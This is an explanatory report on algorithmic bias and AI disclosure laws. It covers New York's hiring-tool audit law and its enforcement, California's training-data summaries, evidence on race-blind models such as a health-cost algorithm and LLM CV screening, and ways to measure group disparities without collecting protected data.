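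In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This can be true even though almost every ratio in the reports the students collected was above 0.80, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. The students' 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, about 30 each. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

Many of the figures provide little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Where real data are too scarce, auditors may use "test data", as they did in 16% of the reports. In some of these reports, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores do not systematically favor any group, whatever the hiring tool does, so those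 results provide no information about the tool.

Missing records were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. For example, a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women gives the women a comfortable ratio of 0.90. But there might be another 20 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 / 120, or 0.375, and their ratio would be 0.75. If the tool advanced all 20 women instead, the ratio would be about 1.08.

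Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many records were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, because it puts all the unknown applicants in one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even so, a published ratio of 0.90 is much less reassuring for an applicant than it appears.

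Employers must also stop using a tool once its last audit is more than a year old, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy lost access to the earlier figures.

Despite these serious defects, the documents had some value. Without the law, the public would have had almost none of these figures, and researchers could not have shown how often the audits found low ratios for some racial groups. But the information was more useful to people with hundreds of hours to spare than to the job applicants it was meant for.

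### An enforcer that waited for complaints

The city put a consumer protection agency in charge of the law. In June 2025, the agency's commissioner told the city council that it was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources. The commissioner also said the agency had taken an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

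Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

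The department had taken the 32 companies from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications listing employers that had posted an audit. It therefore inspected only companies that had made some effort to comply, and none that had posted nothing.

The department relied on complaints to catch the others, and it received two from July 2023 to June 2025 (Hoodline, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because applicants usually learn from the notice that a tool has screened them. Employers that break the law most completely, by sending no notice, are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

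The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that with its resources it could mainly just act on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to get technical help with its reviews and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt expect tougher enforcement as a result, but they work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

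WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. These changes could fix the shallow reviews, but they would not change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves from the law.

### Summaries of training data

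Laws requiring transparency about the data used in AI models have had similar problems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Shen and colleagues, describes three gaps that make such laws ineffective: between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose, between the rule and its enforcement, and between the disclosure and any change in what companies do.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required generative AI developers to provide summaries of their training data. The summaries must cover where the data came from, roughly how many data points there were, whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, and when and how it collected and cleaned them. They must also state whether the data include copyrighted, personal, or synthetic (machine-generated) material. Lawmakers wanted Californians to be able to make informed purchases, and supporters hoped the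 law would also reduce bias and ease disputes over privacy and copyright.

The summary can't do most of that. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on a particular book learns only that the data include some copyrighted works. The developer would have to let people submit a text and get a yes or no, and Shen and colleagues found no law that requires this. The EU's summary covers the types of data and whether copyright protects any of them, but it doesn't let people check for a particular text. A description of the data is also a poor guide to whether a model is biased, because a developer can train a fair model on unrepresentative data by giving more weight to the groups that appear less often, and representative data don't guarantee a fair model.

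Part of this vagueness was a concession to the bill's opponents. Early drafts of AB 2013 asked for "a description" of the data, and opponents objected that the bill was technically unworkable and would expose trade secrets. Legislators changed the phrase to "a high-level summary", let developers give the number of data points as a general range, and confined the bill to generative AI. If the resulting documents are uninformative, as critics say, the companies that lobbied for looser requirements are partly responsible.

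OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted disclosures. OpenAI's short document lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which together cover nearly everything a model could learn from. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative products, from advertising to YouTube. It said that its datasets may include copyrighted works and that some include personal or aggregate consumer information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to answer every item in the law, including how it acquires and processes data. xAI instead sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it destroys trade secrets.

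This is better than nothing, since training data is one of the subjects AI companies volunteer the least information about. But Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

Enforcement differs between California and the EU. AB 2013 doesn't prescribe a format or name an agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general can probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, which is hard to show. Money an author lost because a company used their book would be a different injury. The European Commission published a template in July 2025 that tells developers what to disclose and where. From August 2026, it can fine them under the EU's AI Act for breaches of this kind, up to €15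 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A bigger fine doesn't help much if the regulator can't tell whether a developer's summary of its training data is true. Testing the finished model can't establish what went into it, because a model may never reproduce a document it learned from, and researchers have shown that it can produce a passage word for word that wasn't in its training data. A regulator would need access to the data itself. Developers, like New York's employers, may also find it cheaper to stay vague, because a truthful summary can help people suing over copyright.

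### The example of food labels

Campaigners for disclosure laws often ask for a "nutrition label" for AI. Shen and colleagues found that the US government had largely left companies to police themselves on food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which regulates meat labels, then stopped checking by random sample. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no right to sue under federal law, though competitors do.

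Food labels are also easier to check than claims about AI training data. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice without the maker's help, and the agencies employ many scientists who know how to do it. If regulators could not keep vitamin figures accurate, they will find it harder to check a claim about trillions of words of training text they have never seen.

Even an accurate label can have a perverse effect. After a US law made food companies declare sesame, which can cause allergic reactions, more products began to list it as an ingredient, because a company is unlikely to get into trouble for declaring too much. An AI developer could also declare too much by stating that its data "may include" copyrighted material, whether or not it does. Google's statement under AB 2013 uses those words about copyright, though it is more definite about personal information.

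A label also helps shoppers choose only if they have an alternative. Developers train most large models on as much of the internet as they can gather, so a customer who objects to training on copyrighted work may find that every good model has the same fault. Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosures for journalists, academics and campaign groups, who can study them and put pressure on companies in ways that a single customer can't. They also note that Mexico seems to enforce its food labelling laws more strictly than the United States does, so other disclosure laws need not repeat the American record.

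### When publication changed a product

The strongest evidence that publication can change what companies sell comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether a face was male or female. They tested the products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

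Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results the following year in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found that their error rates for the same group were still 31% and 22.5%.

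The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that being named made a difference. The first round didn't include Amazon or Kairos, so they might have been improving too, from a worse start. The three named companies also knew which photographs critics would use, and may have improved more on those than on faces in general. Still, drops of that size within months are hard to explain by routine updates.

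No law required this audit, so it supports disclosure in general more than it supports mandates. A defender of self-regulation could count it as a success for public pressure. But the conditions for an audit were unusually good. Anyone could pay for access to the software, send it photographs and count the mistakes, without asking the companies for anything else. The audit produced one comparable figure for each named company's product, and engineers could act on it by retraining the model. An outsider can't audit an employer's hiring tool this way, because the employer holds the records of applicants and rejections. In such cases, a legal duty could add something that public pressure can't.

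### What makes a disclosure law work

The claim is true of Local Law 144 as the city enforced it up to 2025, with small exceptions such as the employer that stopped using its tools. It is also largely true of AB 2013 so far. It is false of disclosure in general, and the differences between the laws help explain why.

| | Local Law 144 | AB 2013 | EU training-data summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Employers, depending on how much weight they give the tool | Developers of generative AI | Developers of general-purpose models |
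| Format | Prescribed figures, in any layout | None prescribed | Official template |
| Who enforces it | City consumer agency, mostly after complaints | No agency named | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| What an outsider can check | Little without the applicants' data | Little without the training data | Little without the training data |

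The most useful change to New York's law would be to stop employers from deciding whether it covers them. Wright and colleagues suggest that it should apply to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. A missing audit would then be much better evidence of a breach. Gerchick and colleagues would add a public register, run by the enforcing agency, in which employers must file an audit before they start using a tool. The agency could then find offenders by checking the register for gaps instead of waiting for an applicant to complain, and nobody could replace last year's figures unnoticed.

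The incentives are harder to fix. At present, an employer with a bad ratio takes a bigger risk by posting it than by hiding it. Larger fines and regular inspections would make hiding it riskier. The city or the federal government could also make disclosure safer by protecting employers from some liability for results they publish and then act on, but that would weaken the position of the people best placed to sue over a discriminatory tool. Setting a minimum acceptable ratio would give the audit a consequence, but it would also give employers and auditors a strong reason to choose data that meet it, and the random test data suggest that this could be easy. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has combined a duty to tell people about AI in employment decisions with a ban on using it to discriminate, so the law doesn't rely on disclosure alone (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

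None of these changes would ensure that a disclosure is accurate. To check that, someone outside the company needs enough access to repeat the test, as Raji and Buolamwini had with the face software. A law can give that access to a regulator or an independent auditor without giving it to the public. The EU's template and fines address missing or unstructured summaries, California's most obvious problem, but a developer could fill in every box inaccurately and an outside reader could not tell.

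California has since tried a law that depends less on people reading the disclosures. SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow those plans. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own plan. This makes the kind of promise that companies made to the White House enforceable in court. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose first public summary is not due until 2027.

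## The claim that a model that never sees race or sex cannot discriminate

Le and Miyara's list of misconceptions includes the belief that a hiring tool cannot treat some groups worse than others if it isn't given applicants' race or sex. New York's law is based on the assumption that hiring tools might do this, but a company can use the belief to argue that its own tool can't. If the belief were right, there would be little point in auditing the tool for bias or publishing its results by group.

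This claim has a reasonable argument behind it. Discriminating against a woman usually means treating her worse because she is a woman, and a program can't do that if it can't tell who is a woman. A recruiter, by contrast, may react to a name or a face without noticing. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) partly agree in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, writing that an algorithm has "no intrinsic preference for discrimination, and no ulterior motives". But they say this only of algorithms whose designers chose the right goal and the right data, and they think it naive, even dangerous, to assume that an algorithm is objective.

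### What leaving out the trait guarantees

Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness". *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) explains that, under this approach, an algorithm is fair so long as it doesn't explicitly use protected traits to reach a decision. Two people whose records match on everything except those traits therefore get the same prediction.

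A model that never sees race or sex cannot use either one directly, but its results can still be biased, meaning that errors or outcomes differ between groups in ways the purpose of the decision doesn't justify. Two equally good applicants from different groups may have different files. Applicants with identical files may also not be equally good, since a low rating from a prejudiced manager looks the same as a low rating from a fair one.

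### How bias gets in anyway

The best-known way a model can discriminate without seeing race or sex is through proxies, which are inputs that stand in for them. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that a model can infer someone's sex from their name. American neighbourhoods are segregated enough that an address is often a good clue to race. Training selects whichever inputs predict best, so a model may end up relying on addresses without anyone intending it. Proxies can also be deliberate. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a firm that uses postcodes to exclude people of a certain ethnicity.

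Designers can also try to remove proxies for race and sex, but they may have little data left. In parole decisions, even the number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in past policing. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes this as a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

Bias can also come from the target, which is what the model learns to predict. A data-entry firm that wants productive staff might train its model to predict hours at work, because hours are easy to count. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this choice of target matters if women at the firm work shorter hours because they do more of the childcare. The model would then rank a woman below a man who enters the same amount of data in a longer day.

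Training a model to predict past human decisions is especially risky. In the 1980s a British medical school trained a program on its old admissions files, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's staff had. The staff had marked good applicants as rejects, and deleting sex and origin from the inputs would not have corrected those labels.

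Finally, there may be too little data about one group. A firm knows how people perform only if it has hired them. If it has hired 950 men and 50 women, the pattern that best fits its records will be close to the men's pattern, and its predictions for women will probably be less accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues also imagine a manager who feels threatened by very able women and hires only women who interview badly. The women in the firm's records would then be weaker than the women who apply, and a model that could tell the sexes apart, even indirectly, would underrate women who apply later.

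Unequal errors don't always have such a clear cause. COMPAS, which some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, does not take race as an input. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both could be right, because researchers have proved that an imperfect model can't generally achieve both kinds of equality when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Leaving out race therefore doesn't ensure equal error rates, but whether COMPAS was biased depends partly on which kind of equality matters more.

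### Predicting cost instead of health

That dispute is much harder to sustain when the target is plainly wrong. Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing support to its sickest patients and finds them with a model that predicts medical costs. Ann and Beth each need 10 units of care. The health system spends $1,000 per unit on patients from Ann's racial group but $700 on patients from Beth's, perhaps because Beth's group lives further from the clinics. The model correctly predicts that Ann will cost $10,000 and Beth $7,000. If the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only Ann gets the support.

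A model can discriminate by race without being given anyone's race. Suppose a model uses last year's bills to predict what each person's care will cost. People in one racial group qualify if they need more than 8 units of care, while people in another must need more than 11.4. Checking the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference, because its cost predictions are correct.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports this fault in a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for such programmes. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. The product used age, sex and the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but specifically excluded race.

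The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

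The cause was the product's prediction target, total medical spending. It predicted spending about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers to care, such as transport and time off work, as well as lower trust in doctors and doctors' own prejudices.

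They then trained three models on the hospital's data, excluding race, and varied only what each model was trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
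|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to illness nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, to 26.7%. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that wants to save money. The study's better-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase is a good measure of how unequal the selection was, but 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

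Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within each score band, at that band's actual enrolment rate, would have produced 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis beyond the one hospital, on 3.7 million patients nationally, and found that Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, still without using race as an input, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

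Most studies of commercial algorithms can show that outcomes differ but not why. Obermeyer and colleagues could investigate the cause because they had the product's inputs, scores and target, and records of what later happened to each patient. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The patient data are confidential, so they released a synthetic version instead. A true statement that the product did not use race would not have revealed the fault, but disclosing that it predicted spending, together with illness rates by race at each score, would have.

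### What language models infer from a CV

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a model that used structured insurance records. Language models can read whole documents, which contain many more clues to a person's race or sex. Employers often remove names from CVs before screening them, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is enough to prevent discrimination.

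Researchers wrote 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. They kept the qualifications the same but varied the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. None of the advertisements required a particular language. The models they tested could identify both ethnicity and gender with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

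The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but inferring gender took several clues, none of which needed to be conclusive. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 on gender with only the languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. An employer that looked for one obvious proxy to delete could easily miss this combined effect.

The clues affected decisions too. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each CV with a version without those clues. The gap in win rate between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. CVs suggesting Chinese men came top most often, and those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants tended to rank lowest. Asking the models to explain their choices did not reliably help.

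A robotics club could signal technical skill as well as gender, so some of the preferences may have been reasonable. But in a further test, the CVs differed only in the language listed, and all four models favored the Chinese-associated version most often. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, and they present the gaps as a measure of the models' weakness, not an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

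*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tests another clue to race, the applicant's college. The researchers added membership of a college alumni group to anonymised CVs, using two historically Black colleges and two mainly white ones. A college can also signal prestige or region, so different treatment might have had nothing to do with race. To test this, they used separate data to identify patterns associated with race in the models' internal calculations, then removed those patterns. The bias fell significantly, which is good evidence that race was part of the reason for it.

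A language model can also add clues about a candidate's gender when it writes a CV. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German CVs from 30 anonymous profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple word-counting program correctly classified the original name as male or female 83% of the time for CVs by GPT-4o-mini and 88% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for guessing. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women.

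The same program could barely distinguish German names from Turkish ones, so these clues don't always remain. Leininger and colleagues also stress that recovering someone's gender doesn't prove that an employer's system will use it. Applicants can partly address the problem by leaving their names out when they ask a model to write a CV.

### What the law asks for

Developers still have a good reason to leave race and sex out of a model. US law forbids "disparate treatment", which includes using a protected trait against someone even when the statistics support it. An employer that finds women leave sooner than men may not favour men for that reason. Leaving out sex stops a model from applying such a rule openly. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2020) argues that this approach is obsolete now that large datasets contain many correlated traits, but acknowledges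 that many legal standards demand it. A company that says its model doesn't use race may simply be obeying the law.

Discrimination law also covers effects. Under the doctrine of "disparate impact", some US civil rights statutes require an organisation to justify a practice that disadvantages one group much more than others. European law has a similar rule against indirect discrimination, and lack of intent is no defence. An organisation can therefore break the law by using a model that never receives data on race or sex. Such discrimination is difficult to prove, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, because rejected applicants can't see how the model treated everyone else.

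The claim is true about the direct use of race or sex but false about outcomes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) likewise notes that leaving out the trait reduces explicit bias but can't rule out bias through proxies.

### Whether machines are easier to check than people

People who call machines neutral still have a serious argument for using them, which is that even a biased model may be fairer than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and colleagues provide some evidence for this from a simulation using data on New York City bail decisions. They estimate that following an algorithm's predictions instead of judges' could cut the jail population by 42% with no more defendants missing court. Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most, as they made up nearly 90% of those in jail.

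This claim is a poor argument for leaving models uninspected. Kleinberg and colleagues mainly argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of bias may lie, or may not know why one candidate seemed better, and nobody can rerun the interview with a candidate of another race. With a model, an investigator can change one detail of an application and see whether the score changes.

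The investigator can also examine how the firm built the model. Kleinberg and colleagues propose that firms store the training data, the target, the inputs they considered and the training procedure. An investigator could then retrain the model with a different target and see whether the gap between groups shrinks, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. If a model honestly retrained from the same materials predicts much better than the firm's, somebody may have tampered with the firm's model. Reading the code is less useful, because the only general way to find out what a model will do is to run it.

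All this works only if the records exist and investigators can see them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Systems that retrain constantly, such as web search, may not store enough to reconstruct an earlier version. An employer that screens CVs with someone else's language model usually can't supply the training data, but an outsider can still test the model with altered CVs, as Tan and colleagues did.

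### When including the trait is fairer

Leaving out a trait can even create an error. Suppose Ann and Beth's hospital switches its model from predicting cost to predicting need, but the model's only input is last year's bills. A $7,000 bill corresponds to 7 units of need in Ann's group and 10 in Beth's. If half the patients with that bill come from each group, the model's best prediction for all of them is 8.5, which is too low for everyone in Beth's group and too high for everyone in Ann's. A model that also had race as an input could predict need correctly for both groups.

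Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated college admissions using a national survey that followed American students from 1988. Their sample was 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had gone on to four-year colleges. They predicted college grades from school records, with and without race, and compared the classes a college could admit if it accepted that 14% of admitted students would average below 2.75 out of 4. The class would be 7% Black with the race-blind model and 19% Black with the race-aware model.

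The difference arose because school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. The race-aware model rated some Black students among the safest whom the race-blind model had rated as high risks, and these students would gain most from its use. Because places are limited, other applicants would lose out, including some weaker Black students whom the race-blind model had overrated. The sample of Black students was small, and the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

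Including race or sex in a model doesn't always help the disadvantaged group. If women leave a firm sooner because managers treat them badly, a model given applicants' sex will score women lower for it. Including the trait helps a group when the other inputs understate what its members can do or need, and hurts the group when the trait itself predicts a worse outcome. Designers can find out which applies only by testing the model with and without the trait.

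The law may not allow a fairer model that considers race. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to be very uncomfortable with models that explicitly consider race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The health-care product's manufacturer didn't face this problem, because the experimental fix kept race out of the model's inputs and only the people checking the results needed to know patients' race.

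## The claim that bias cannot be checked without collecting protected-class data

The people who tested the health-care product had hospital records of each patient's race, but many companies have no such records for their customers. When a regulator or journalist asks how their model treats different groups, these companies can answer that they don't collect that data and so have nothing to report. They may add that anyone who wants error rates by race is asking them to build a register of their customers' race.

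This is one of the better arguments against disclosure, because even people with no interest in protecting the company are wary of registers of protected-class data. But it combines three separate claims: that a fair model needs the protected trait as an input, that a tester needs it to measure differences between groups, and that the operator must therefore collect it from everybody.

To compare groups, testers have to know, or estimate, who belongs to each one. For example, the approval rate for women is the number of women approved divided by the number of women who applied. The model itself doesn't need that information. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) describes a search through many possible lending models, none of which used protected-class data. The search found several that performed as well as the original with smaller gaps between groups.

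The operator also does not have to ask everybody. If a bank approves 80% of one group and 60% of another, it could measure the 20-point gap to within about four points using reliable answers from 1,000 randomly chosen applicants in each group. Someone other than the bank could also run the test.

### Asking a sample, or someone who already knows

The simplest alternative is a voluntary survey, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't, which is its main weakness. Suppose the bank writes to applicants after its decisions, and 40% of the successful ones reply but only 20% of the rejected ones. The survey would show approval rates of about 89% and 75%, a gap of 14 points instead of the true 20. Asking before the decision avoids this problem, but applicants then have the most reason to suspect that their answer will count against them. Some will leave the question blank, and missing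 answers were a serious defect in New York's hiring audits.

Another option is to link the operator's files to records that somebody else already holds. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from home. The profile scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home, and used no data on their origins. In 2024 Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, obtained group totals from Statistics Netherlands, which could link the students to data on their migration background. The totals showed that DUO had singled out students with a non-European background disproportionately often. The government apologised that year for indirect discrimination and later set aside about €61 million to repay students. Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned in 2020 that even the organisation responsible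 may not notice this kind of discrimination.

Linking works well in the Netherlands because the statistics office has a record for nearly every resident. Elsewhere, testers may have only the census averages for an applicant's neighbourhood. They then have to treat each applicant as a typical resident, which could be badly wrong if loan applicants are richer, or more often white, than their neighbours.

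A trusted third party can also supply the missing labels. In 2020 Airbnb began having an outside contractor look at guests' first names and profile photographs and record the race that a host would probably perceive. The company reported in 2022 that guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their booking attempts and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. Perceived race is the right measure when hosts choose guests by their photographs, but it would be less suitable for testing a credit model that doesn't use photographs. The public also has to trust the company's choice of contractor and its account of the results.

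### Fictitious applicants

Testers can avoid using real people's data by inventing applicants who differ only in a sign of race or sex. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 made-up job applications to 108 large US employers and reported the results in 2022. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points compared with distinctively white names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, they could be confident that the names caused the difference.

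The same approach works on automated systems. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an experiment by Datta and colleagues, who created simulated internet users with their gender declared as male or female. Google showed the simulated men more advertisements from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could not tell why, because they could not see how Google, the advertisers and other users' behaviour had combined to produce the result.

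But a matched test shows only how a system reacts to a signal when everything else is equal. It would have missed the fault in the health-care product, because that product gave patients with the same insurance claims the same score, whatever their race. A bank that passes a matched test could still have a large gap in approval rates between groups.

Outsiders who test lenders generally make enquiries but stop before applying, because a false statement on a US loan application can be a crime. The lender can avoid this problem by running altered copies of old applications through its own model.

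### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US regulators often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. The method starts with the census list of common surnames, which gives the racial mix of people with each name, and then adjusts that mix for where the person lives.

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to three in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and one in every 100,000 of its white residents. The method multiplies 40 by 3 to get 120, and 60 by 1 to get 60. The applicant therefore has a 120 in 180 chance of being Black, or about 67%. This calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surnames don't vary with neighbourhood, which is only roughly true.

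Marc Elliott and colleagues tested the method in 2009 on 1.9 million members of a health plan who had stated their race. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 overall, though it was poor at identifying Native American and multiracial people. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department relied on such estimates in a case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and $18 million in penalties.

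A method that puts most people in the correct group can still mismeasure the gap between groups. If a bank approves 80% of 1,000 applicants from group A and 60% of 1,000 from group B, the true gap is 20 percentage points. If the tester assigns a random 20% of each group to the other, the measured gap falls to about 12 points.

| | People from A | People from B | Approved | Measured approval rate |
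|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 800 | 200 | 640 + 120 = 760 | 76% |
| Labelled B | 200 | 800 | 160 + 480 = 640 | 64% |

The measured gap is 12 points, but the true gap is 20. The mistake could also matter legally, because the true impact ratio of 60 / 80, or 0.75, fails the four-fifths rule, while the measured ratio of 64 / 76, or 0.84, passes it. If group B were a tenth of the applicants, the people wrongly labelled B would outnumber those correctly labelled B, and the measured gap would shrink to under six points.

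Testers can fairly easily correct for random errors in group labels if they know how common the errors are. If two groups are the same size and 20% of each is mislabeled as the other, the measured gap between them is 60% of the true gap. Dividing a measured gap of 12 percentage points by 0.6 therefore gives the true gap of 20 points.

In practice, mistakes are rarely random. The method recognises Black people most easily in segregated neighbourhoods, where incomes may be lower. Suppose half of group B lives in such places and has a 50% approval rate, while the other half lives in mixed areas and has a 70% rate. If the tester labels the first half correctly but puts the second half in group A, the measured rates are about 77% for A and 50% for B. The measured gap is then 27 points, larger than the real one.

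Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues found this pattern in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), using public mortgage data that included applicants' race. They estimated race from location alone and compared the resulting gaps with the real ones. When they assigned people to a group only if the probability passed a threshold, they generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. When they instead counted each person fractionally, so that the applicant in the surname example would count as two-thirds Black and one-third white, they tended to understate it.

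Under some conditions, two methods of estimating a gap between groups err in opposite directions, so the true gap must lie between their estimates. Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to study US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so they estimated it, and they checked their assumptions on people whose race appeared in North Carolina's voter records. They concluded that the agency audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The range is wide, but even its lower end was alarming, and the agency acknowledged that its own early findings also suggested a disparity.

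A US company that knows its customers' names and addresses can therefore check for racial gaps and publish the uncertain result as a range. The claim is stronger for disability, religion and sexual orientation, because a surname and an address reveal these much less reliably. To check for those gaps, the tester will probably need to ask at least some of the people concerned.

### What European law allows

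The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex isn't one of them, so a European employer can compare its treatment of men and women without needing an exception. Estimating ethnicity from names doesn't avoid the rule, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the rule also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly.

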